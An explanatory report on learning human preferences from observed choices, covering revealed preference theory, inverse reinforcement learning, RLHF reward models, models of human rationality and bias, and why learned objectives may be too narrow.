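# Learning human preferences from observed choices and the risk of narrow value objectives

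## What it means to learn wants from choices

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from what they choose. In route planning, for example, drivers care about travel time, tolls, directness and road surface. Few could say how much of one they would trade for another, but they do choose routes. Engineers at Google used de-identified records of those trips to fit a score to every stretch of road, so that the routes people drove would have high totals. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives an example from Nottingham. Google Maps had marked one road as private property because of a large gate, and sent drivers a longer way. Drivers regularly went through the gate anyway, since it is almost never closed, and the fitted scores came to favour that road.

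With the new scores, the share of real trips that exactly matched the suggested route rose by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for scooters, motorcycles and other two-wheelers, relative to the earlier system. The technical paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), reports this as an improvement in "route quality", which is a bit generous, because a match means that the software predicted what the driver did. The match rate doesn't measure whether the driver would have been better off on another road. The Nottingham drivers also knew that the gate stays open, a fact missing from Google's data, so their choices were evidence about the road at least as much as about their tastes.

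### The basic terms

An observed choice is any recorded selection a person makes from a set of options, such as a route, a purchase, a click, a demonstration of a task, or an answer to "which of these two is better?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Preferences are called revealed when an observer infers them from people's choices, and stated when people report them themselves.

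A utility function turns preferences into numbers, so that u(X) > u(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y. This definition uses only the order of the numbers, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as scores of 300, 2 and 1. For a machine that acts under uncertainty, the sizes of the gaps also matter, because it has to weigh a small chance of something excellent against the certainty of something fair. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to infer the gaps from a person's choices between lotteries. Some preferences fit no utility function. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

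Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, giving it numerical rewards and adjusting its behaviour so that it collects more of them. The reward function assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and the policy determines what the agent does in each situation. The usual aim is a policy that maximises the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the Maps case, the scores on the roads are the reward function and the turn-by-turn advice is the policy. Barnes gives as a reason for learning the scores rather than the advice that the same scores work for every destination, while the advice has to change with each one.

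Inferring a reward function from choices requires a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants produce their choices. For example, a driver who takes the long way home may like the view or may not know about the short way. The recorded choice is the same in both cases, so the software can only decide between these explanations by using its human model.

Chatbots get much of their manner from a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) set the pattern for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward. In RLHF, a person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour. The software fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains on that function. The method aims to ask the person as few questions as possible. For a language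 model, the person compares written answers instead of clips, and the fitted reward function is a neural network called the reward model.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the reward model as a model of human preferences that acts as a reward function, and warns that preferences and rewards are different kinds of thing. A preference compares two items, while a reward is a number attached to one. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the result can also be hard to check. Researchers can measure how well the trained agent does if a known reward function generated the comparisons, but if the comparisons came from a person and no such function is written down, they can only watch the agent and judge.

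### From Samuelson to inverse reinforcement learning

Economists were the first to face the problem of learning wants from choices. According to Hands's *The Road to Rationalization*, economists in the 1870s treated utility as a quantity of felt pleasure. Their successors in the 1930s dropped the quantities and kept only rankings of better and worse. Paul Samuelson thought they should go further, because a ranking in someone's head is no easier to observe than a pleasure. In a 1938 paper, he complained that even the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept" and proposed building a theory of consumer demand from behaviour alone, without mentioning mental states.

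The central rule is one of consistency. Say a shopper spends £10 on basket X in a week when basket Y would have cost £8. The shopper could have had Y, so the purchase reveals a preference for X. Prices then change, and the shopper pays £10 for Y when X would have cost £9. This breaks what Samuelson's followers call the weak axiom of revealed preference: if a choice has revealed X preferred to Y, no other choice should reveal Y preferred to X. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, set out the result that makes the idea practical, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Take any finite list of prices and purchases. Some utility function accounts for the whole list if and only if the list passes a similar consistency test, one that covers chains of comparisons as well as single pairs. (The theorem promises *some* function. Several may fit the same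 list, and that trouble comes back in machine learning.)

Economists still derive rankings from choices and test choices for consistency, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they have largely declined to follow Samuelson in doing away with mental states. One objection to doing so is that choices also depend on beliefs. A student picks a degree based partly on what the student thinks it will lead to, so the choice alone does not show how the student values the outcomes. Another objection comes from cases like that of Erna, a dinner guest. When a single apple is left in the basket, Erna politely takes nothing, but when there is an apple and an orange, Erna takes the apple. Judged by these choices alone, Erna prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing. Erna's wish not to take the last piece explains both choices, but it does not appear in the list of options.

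The view that preferences are only patterns in choice, which some economists still hold, is a poor starting point for a machine that should help someone, though it may do no harm in predicting demand. If the view were right, nobody could choose against their own preferences, and the machine would have no grounds for treating any choice as a mistake.

In machine learning, Russell posed the matching problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998): given an agent's behaviour, find the reward it is pursuing. Ng and Russell gave three methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. The problem has been called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) ever since. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes their two reasons for wanting the reward: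 to model how humans and animals learn, and to build an agent that behaves successfully in some domain. An agent can also copy the behaviour directly, but they thought a reward function often describes it far more compactly.

Driving was an early practical example. A driver trades off factors such as speed, distance to other cars and lane changes. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that it is hard to write down exactly how drivers do this but easy to watch them do it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares the engineer who studies expert drivers with the labour economist who studies workers choosing between job offers and the health researcher who studies doctors choosing treatments. All three have a log of decisions but cannot see the reward.

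The two fields now share a problem and a good deal of mathematics, but their founders had opposite aims. Samuelson hoped to get rid of the hidden quantity behind people's choices, while Russell and Ng wanted to recover it because a machine can act on it.

### Two meanings of "narrow"

People who worry about such machines often call what the machines learn "narrow", and they use the word in two distinct senses.

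The first is about scope. Paul Christiano, who also led the 2017 work on comparing clips, describes a range of meanings for an AI that "learns what I want". At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing that person's goals after their death, and it might adopt quite different subgoals from theirs over months or years if it judged that these served their real aims better. At the narrow end, it learns the subgoals the person is already pursuing, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday, preferably without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without introducing others. It may correct errors that the person would recognise as errors, but it does not pursue something else for their own good.

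Rohin Shah distinguishes ambitious from narrow value learning a little differently. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious version as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function has to capture what humans care about well enough that a system maximising it could make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves. Shah treats this as a way of *defining* good behaviour, and allows it unlimited computing power and almost any data, even records of what a person would do in a simulated world with false memories. Shah describes narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain, with no expectation that it will carry over to new circumstances. Domains vary in size, so a system that learns which foods someone likes is very narrow, while one that successfully helps with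 that person's life goals is hardly narrow at all.

The two accounts differ on imitation. Shah counts a program that copies a skilled worker's movements as narrow value learning, because its behaviour is right in its domain. On Christiano's account this is less clear, since the program may contain nothing like a subgoal. Shah answers that imitation good enough to work would have to pick up the subgoals anyway, which seems plausible for complicated tasks but doubtful for simple ones. The difference matters little here, because both accounts concern how much of a person's life the learning covers. An objective is narrow in scope if it covers only one domain, as in Shah's account, or only near-term subgoals, as in Christiano's.

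In the second sense, an objective is narrow in content if it leaves out things the person cares about that the system's actions affect. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, explain why this happens so easily. A reinforcement learning agent optimises only the features in its reward function, so a designer has to specify what to do and also the much larger set of things not to do. Designers forget most of that second set, such as telling a household robot not to break the furniture, because the world around them already satisfies it. Learning from choices does not remove the difficulty, because people's choices carry no information about how much they care about something that never differed between their options.

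An objective can be narrow in one sense and not in the other:

| | Narrow in scope? | Narrow in content? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar assistant that only books meetings, and gives proper weight to everything its bookings affect: the user's time, other people's convenience, travel, privacy | Yes | No |
| A life adviser that guides every decision a person makes for forty years, and scores each by its effect on lifetime earnings | No | Yes |

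The adviser's objective reaches into every domain and decades ahead, and it still has no place for friendship or sleep.

Unlike its scope, an objective's content can become too narrow when the system gains new abilities. Suppose the calendar assistant gets access to the user's bank account so that it can pay for train tickets. Its objective has not changed, and it still only books meetings. But its actions now affect the user's savings, which the objective leaves out, so the objective has become narrow in content.

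### The single-objective maximiser

A single-objective maximiser is an agent that pushes one score as high as it can and gives no weight to anything else. The worry is that it will do this with a score that leaves out some of what the person cares about, and so neglect those things. A single score that included everything the person cares about would not have this problem.

The route planner in Google Maps fits the literal definition of a maximiser, because it looks for the path with the highest total and ignores everything else. It is fairly harmless, since it can only suggest roads and the driver is free to turn off. How dangerous a maximiser is depends a good deal on how many different actions it can take, how hard it searches among them, and whether somebody can notice a bad result and correct it.

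A system's learned objective is what it infers from people's choices and then acts on. In practice, this objective will capture only part of what people want. The central question is whether it can still support helpful action or whether it brings back the failures of a machine that maximises one thing. Christiano thinks that learning with a narrow scope can achieve more than it first appears to, while others doubt that it is enough for machines that plan much better than people.

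The work follows a rough order. Designers first choose which behaviour to learn from and how to model the human. They then fit an objective to the recorded behaviour and choose a form in which to store it. Before giving that objective to a capable agent, they need to predict what will happen when the agent maximises it and measure how far the agent can do so before the results turn bad. Once the system starts helping someone, people have to keep checking for things its objective leaves out.

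## Choosing which behaviour to learn from

A designer first has to decide which behaviour to treat as evidence of what people want. A household robot could learn from its owner's demonstrations, from the owner's comparisons of two routes, from a push when it gets too close to a vase, from a thumbs-up, or from the way the owner has left the furniture. A shopping site mostly has clicks and purchases. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that software can treat all these different kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options.

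### Options and what they stand for

Their account uses an option set, C, and a grounding function, ψ. The option set contains everything the person could have chosen. It is explicit when someone picks one of two video clips, and implicit when someone switches off a robot they could have left running. The grounding function maps each option to something the robot could do. Software needs this mapping because a reward function scores only the robot's behaviour, not a person's push or button press. For example, pressing the off switch maps to whatever the robot had done so far followed by standing still, while leaving the switch alone maps to the rest of the robot's planned route.

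Jeon and colleagues assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a rationality parameter β. The probability of choosing option c* is then

P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c in C. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person picks the highest-scoring option almost every time. The robot doesn't know r, so it uses the formula in reverse: it considers many candidate reward functions and shifts its belief towards those that make the observed choice likely.

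For a comparison, the option set is the two routes shown, and ψ leaves them unchanged. Suppose one candidate reward function gives 2 points to the route around a rug and 1 point to the route across it. With β = 1, it predicts that the person will pick the route around the rug with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73. A candidate with the two scores swapped predicts 0.27. If the person picks the route around, the odds in favour of the first candidate rise by a factor of about 2.7. If both routes end at the robot's charger, the choice gives no information about how much the person cares about the robot reaching it.

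For a correction, imagine that a robot arm is carrying coffee over a laptop and the owner pushes it 10 cm to the side. The option set is every push the owner could have given, including none. The grounding function takes the arm's original path, moves one point of it by the size of the push, and bends the rest smoothly to fit. To keep the sum short, say that the only options were no push, 10 cm and 30 cm, and call the resulting paths ξ₀, ξ₁₀ and ξ₃₀. Then

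P(10 cm) = exp(β · r(ξ₁₀)) / [exp(β · r(ξ₀)) + exp(β · r(ξ₁₀)) + exp(β · r(ξ₃₀))].

The push is evidence for reward functions that score the 10 cm path above both of the others. These functions reward keeping clear of the laptop but also penalise long detours. Some systems treat a correction as a comparison between only the old path and the new one. This leaves out the 30 cm path, so the system loses the evidence that the owner didn't want a wide detour.

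So the software's guess about the option set changes what it learns, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set is risky because nobody observes it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a case where earlier option sets were too small. Earlier methods assumed that people correct a robot by moving the robot, but people can also move things in the scene, such as by sliding the laptop out of the way. Software whose option set includes only pushes on the robot would conclude that an owner who moved the laptop was content with the robot's path.

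### What the other signals can and cannot show

Someone who gives a demonstration implicitly chooses among all the paths they could have taken, so one demonstration is evidence against a huge number of alternatives. In the rug example, Jeon and colleagues show that a single demonstration can rule out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, favour dirtying it or penalise reaching the goal. But people can only demonstrate what they are able to do, so if the controls are awkward, the path will include wobbles that the person never wanted.

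A robot can learn from how people have left their surroundings, which requires no extra work from them. Suppose it can reach its destination over a paved path or over a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, so the robot should too. Here the options are all the states the room could have been in, and each maps to the histories of human behaviour that would have produced it. This can teach a robot some of the things designers forget to specify. But different histories can lead to the same state (perhaps someone laid the carpet yesterday), and the room provides no evidence about things people could not change.

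With ratings, a person gives a single item a number, or just a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In experiments cited by Jeon and colleagues, people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore map a punishment to the behaviour the person had expected, rather than using the rating directly as the reward. A thumbs-down then means "worse than I thought you would do". The same act by a robot could get a thumbs-up from a new owner and a thumbs-down from one who has seen it do better.

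Comparisons need no shared scale, which is one reason to prefer them to ratings, and they are fairly easy to give. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it, and that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as secondary data. Some companies also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic used an eight-point scale for early versions of Claude, with no option for a tie, so labellers had to favour one answer even when they saw no difference. Developers usually then reduce these judgements to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference.

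When people click or buy, they choose from options that someone else has selected. A reader chooses among the headlines a feed displays, and a shopper chooses from what is in stock, at that day's prices and within a budget. If a feed never shows a reader poetry, the absence of clicks on poetry is not evidence about the reader's taste. People also click before they have read the article, so a click is a choice between headlines. Purchases take more commitment, but someone who buys the cheap shoes may want the good ones, and the record may not show whether the shoes were a gift.

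### Which signal teaches most

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared four signals by how many candidate reward functions each one leaves standing, for a person who never makes a mistake. With five examples of each in a small simulated world, demonstrations left the fewest, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited examples, comparisons came out ahead, then corrections, demonstrations and stops. Perfect demonstrations show that the best path beats the rest, but however many there are, they don't show how the losing paths rank against each other. Comparisons can set any path against any other. (Larian and colleagues treat a correction as a comparison between two paths, so corrections may deserve a better place than they get here.)

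Real people make mistakes, and this can change which type of feedback a robot should ask for first. Jeon and colleagues had a simulated robot choose what to ask for, and it did best when it started with demonstrations and fine-tuned with comparisons later. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that this order is not always best. They varied the rationality level, β, in simulated grid worlds and calculated how much the robot could expect to learn from the best available question of each type. Demonstrations taught the most when β was high, but comparisons did when β was low, even though the simulated person was equally rational when giving either type of feedback.

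They attribute this to the size of the option set. An erratic demonstrator picks almost at random from all possible paths, and the robot can learn very little from many of them. In a comparison, the robot chooses which two options to show, so it can leave out the uninformative ones.

β also depends on how hard each task is. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give demonstrations with slippery controls and to answer comparisons, which were much easier. Reward learning from the demonstrations improved when they estimated β from people's behaviour on tasks with known rewards, instead of setting it to 1. The gain was particularly large when the robot also chose which type of question to ask. Seven people is a small sample, although the simulations gave similar results. If a designer has to guess β, it is safer to guess too low, because a robot that overestimates β will treat people's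 mistakes as evidence of what they want.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six types of feedback in ten simulated environments. One type was descriptions, in which the teacher scores a whole class of situations rather than one piece of behaviour. Agents trained on descriptions, or on comparisons between descriptions, generally performed best, though demonstrations worked best on a swimming task. But software generated all the feedback from the true reward function, including scores for 10,000 clusters of joint angles and speeds, which a person is unlikely to provide. The result is therefore about how much information each format can hold.

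### Choosing something without wanting it

This report has so far treated a choice as an attempt to get what the person wants, allowing for some errors. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disputed this in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), arguing that choice and preference are different things. Saying that a choice "reveals" a preference assumes that the preference is distinct from the choice, and whether the choice does reveal it is then an open question.

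In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) added that people often act from commitment, meaning that they choose something while believing that another available option would leave them better off. They may do this because of a promise, a tradition or a moral principle. For example, someone might spend every Sunday afternoon with a dull uncle out of duty. A system that inferred that they enjoy his company might wrongly arrange more visits. Cancelling the visits would also be wrong, because the person does want to keep going. The right way to help depends on whether the motive is pleasure or duty, which the record of visits doesn't show.

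Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, also argued that an observer cannot check choices for consistency without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals or norms. Erna, the dinner guest who takes an apple only when there is other fruit in the basket, is a problem for the formula above too. The formula makes the odds of her choosing an apple over nothing depend only on the scores of those two options, so adding an orange should not change the odds. A designer can fix this by treating "the last apple" as a separate option, but only after understanding why Erna left it.

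Some economists reply that they never meant preferences to be motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer hold that standard economics does not address mental processes, and Ken Binmore holds that preferences only capture patterns in choice. Duty, politeness and greed can each produce a pattern, and the theory applies whichever one did. *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’* (Hédoin, 2016) reports the modern version of the reply, that the theory never ruled out motives and so Sen's arguments don't undermine it.

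The reply may successfully defend the theory of demand, but it does not help a designer who wants a machine to benefit people. The encyclopedia concludes that it does not seem possible to tie preferences strongly to both choice and welfare, because so many choices concern things other than the chooser's own welfare. A learned objective that predicts choices well may therefore be a poor guide to what would make someone better off.

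### When people consume more and enjoy it less

Sen's committed visitor acts deliberately, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, look at choices that people make without much thought. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will put it somewhere else.

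Their model applies this to an online platform that shows a user one item after another. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a deliberate self, which plans ahead. Only the deliberate self's satisfaction counts as the user's. After each item, the deliberate self wants to continue with probability q, so it wants to see 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of these items has an average net value of v̄ − W, where v̄ is the average value of the item itself and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

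After that, the deliberate self gets nothing from further items and loses W on each one. But the user can only leave when the impulsive self lets go. With probability p, an item grabs the impulsive self and the user moves straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content, and it adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average. So, for a user who visits at all:

Expected satisfaction = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

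Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Raising p makes sessions longer and satisfaction lower. The deliberate self can foresee this, and if expected satisfaction is negative the user stays away altogether. With v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
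| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The longest sessions in the table give the user no net benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when the platform can change only p. Session length rises with p for as long as the user keeps coming, so a platform that maximises session length raises p until visiting is no better for the user than staying away.

A different site might have p = 0 and q = 0.9. Its users would also see ten items per session on average, but their satisfaction would be 10. A company that measures only session length can't tell the two sites apart. The company in the model wants its users to be satisfied, but it fails because it assumes that people stay only when they want to.

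Moreishness isn't always bad in the model. If the more gripping items are also more valuable, satisfaction can rise with p at first and fall later. The zero in the table is a little optimistic because it depends on users knowing how long they will stay. Someone who keeps underestimating this could end up well below zero. Counting only the deliberate self is also a stipulation, and some people really do want an evening of silly videos.

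### Watching people or asking them

Designers can learn from revealed preferences, stated preferences or both. Behavioural records accumulate at almost no extra cost as people use a product, while asking people what they prefer takes users' time or the company's money. Lambert puts a typical contract for human preference data at around $500,000, and much of the first few batches is thrown away.

A labeller who is paid to provide comparison labels makes a choice but doesn't have to live with the result, so the label is closer to a stated preference than a purchase is. Lambert lists as open questions whether labellers follow their own values or their instructions, and whether judgements made at work apply to the people who use the finished product.

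Stated preferences also mislead. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that they tend to reflect people's ideals and intentions, or the answers that other people would approve of. *Compass* (2026), which is about social media feeds, says that users find it hard to express their preferences accurately. Stated preferences also leave a lot out. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared 698 people's stated news interests with their clicks. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But the overlap between the full lists (the number of categories on both, divided by the number on either) averaged only 0.23. This doesn't show which list is the better guide. Someone who ticks "politics" and reads about football may be wasting time, or may not have thought to tick "sport".

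Asking people has a clearer advantage when they have preferences about their own preferences. A reader may click on celebrity gossip every day but wish not to be the kind of person who does. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that software cannot infer such a wish from behaviour, and that a recommender designed to respect it could hardly avoid asking. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) treats stated preferences as stand-ins for what users would choose after careful consideration, though ticking boxes on a sign-up page involves little of it.

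People can also state preferences about things that never differed between their past options, such as whether a vase stays intact. Asking about these things can therefore make an objective less narrow in content, if the designer thinks of the question.

The two sources work better together than either does alone. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small amount of extra data to work out which content is moreish, then using that to interpret the behavioural records. In the example of the two sites with ten-item sessions, no amount of data on session length would distinguish the sites, but a short survey asking users whether they were glad they had stayed could.

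## Modelling how people choose

A choice depends both on what someone wants and on how they go about choosing, and a record of choices shows only the result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

π = p(R),

where R is the person's reward function, π is their policy, and p is the planner. The planner is everything that turns wants into actions, including beliefs, reasoning, habits and biases. An observer who watches for long enough can learn π. To get from there to R, the observer needs a human model, which here means an assumption about p.

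### The usual assumption

Most systems assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. When someone chooses between just two options, X and Y, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

log [P(X) / P(Y)] = β · (r(X) − r(Y)).

The log-odds of choosing X over Y equal the rationality parameter β times the strength of the person's preference for X over Y. Suppose a careful person with β = 4 prefers tea to coffee by 0.5 points, and a careless person with β = 0.5 prefers tea by 4 points. The log-odds are 2 for both, so each chooses tea about 88% of the time, and we can't tell them apart however many of their choices between tea and coffee we observe.

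This does little harm if β is fixed and the software serves one person, because multiplying all of someone's scores by the same number doesn't change which action is best for them. It matters more when β varies between decisions. If someone chooses jam carefully and a pension carelessly, software that uses one β for both will overestimate how much they care about jam relative to their retirement.

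For a series of decisions, the formula uses the combined value of each action and everything that follows from it. Economists who model such decisions use the same formula, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many real mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A model with only random mistakes can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. If the software assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards,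 it may infer that they enjoy long nights of writing and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

A sensible person can look irrational just because the record is incomplete. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that healthcare data may lack something the decision-maker could see, which can make a near-optimal decision look like a mistake. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decision-maker's actions look optimal. The Nottingham drivers who knew the gate stays open are a similar case.

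### Why any wants can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone puts no limit at all on what a person might want. Take someone who eats a slice of cake every night. At least three combinations of planner and reward function produce this behaviour:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | What a helper should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the option with the highest score | Cake scores 1, no cake scores 0 | Keep cake in the house |
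| Takes the option with the lowest score | Cake scores −1, no cake scores 0 | Get rid of the cake |
| Follows the rule "eat cake at night" and ignores the scores | Everything scores 0 | Nothing in particular |

Watching for more nights or running experiments doesn't help to choose between the accounts, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. If the person accepts an offer of £10 to skip the cake, for example, accepting has the highest score in the first account and the lowest in the second, and the rule in the third gains another clause.

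For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. As a result, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the helper's shortfall at least half the largest possible.

A common remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can have a much shorter program than the behaviour has by itself. But all three accounts of the cake are about that short, because each is the behaviour plus a few extra lines of code. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's real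 wants from their exact opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function gives the same behaviour and makes the program hardly any longer.

The true account is probably longer than these, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner would have to reproduce such details. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is longer, and support this with examples rather than a proof. Their result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account is a single symbol.

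People guess what others want all the time, and they often reach the same answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that did not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

Their example is a hand of poker in which Alice has a full house and decides to call. Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want the money and trust the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. An observer could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but would still need normative assumptions to interpret it. Examining what happens in Alice's brain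 might settle the matter, provided the observer knew what it represented.

If designers assume that people usually act reasonably, given their goals, they can rule out the idea that the cake eater always does what they like least. They still cannot tell whether the person loves cake or has a habit they would like to break, and these two cases call for different help. A designer who picks a human model is partly deciding which of a person's choices count as mistakes, and collecting more data will not settle that.

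### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human choice will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one is good enough. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems on this question, one discouraging and one encouraging.

The discouraging theorem applies when actions lie on a continuous scale. For any record of actions and any assumed human model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the software infers, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

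A tiny quirk can cause this. To adapt an example from the paper's appendix, suppose that someone sets a heating dial anywhere from 0 to 1. If they like the cold, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a very narrow range around 0.9. If the range is narrow enough, they will still almost never choose a setting in it, so the model remains nearly perfect. But if the only recorded setting is 0.9, the software will infer that they like warmth, even though the record is much stronger evidence that they like the cold.

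This requires a quirk at exactly the recorded action, which is unlikely in practice. The encouraging theorem excludes such cases by requiring strong log-concavity. Roughly, if one plots the log-probability of any action against the parameters of the reward function, the curve must have a single peak and bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. (The heating dial breaks this rule, because a setting of 0.9 fits both a love of warmth and a love of cold better than it fits anything in between.) If the real person and the model both satisfy it, then

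average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person and the model.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. Hong and colleagues average it over the situations the person encounters. Halving this measure of error in the human model halves their theorem's limit on the error in the reward. The theorem assumes that a correct human model would identify the reward exactly, which is often false for separate reasons. It also assumes log-concavity, which can fail in ordinary navigation problems, although several natural biases seem to satisfy it.

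Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The software had to infer the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate them. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the assumed human model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards the real players, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large error in the result. This is reassuring, but the software only had to infer a single number, which is much simpler than inferring what someone wants out of life.

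*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studied what happens when the model leaves out a bias. The paper simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or biased in other ways. Observing their behaviour could leave software that assumed they were Boltzmann-rational with a worse estimate of their rewards than it started with. For example, a short-sighted person in a small grid world goes to the nearest reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The software infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

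An approximate model of the bias often avoided most of this damage. In many cases, software given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than software that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped. This fits the linear bound from Hong and colleagues, which allows large reward errors only when the human model is very inaccurate or log-concavity fails.

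A bias can also make someone's preferences easier to infer, provided the software knows about it. In a simulated merging task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and would merge normally if they didn't. Identifying the driver's reward function from the four possibilities required 1.386 nats of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provided 0.696 nats, and the other driver's only 0.004. Random mistakes can help in the same way, because how often someone picks the worse of two options indicates how strongly they prefer the better one, whereas choices without mistakes show only which one they prefer.

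All of these results come from simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that testing them on real people would require knowing those people's true reward functions, which an experimenter could learn only by making assumptions about the same biases being studied.

### Learning biases from data

If designers don't know which biases people have, software could try to learn the planner along with the reward function. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that could represent many ways of planning. Because of the theorem about planners and rewards, they had to add assumptions, the first being that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough alone, because the software could still infer the opposite of the person's reward function and a planner that consistently minimises it. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the software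 knows the person's reward function in some tasks.

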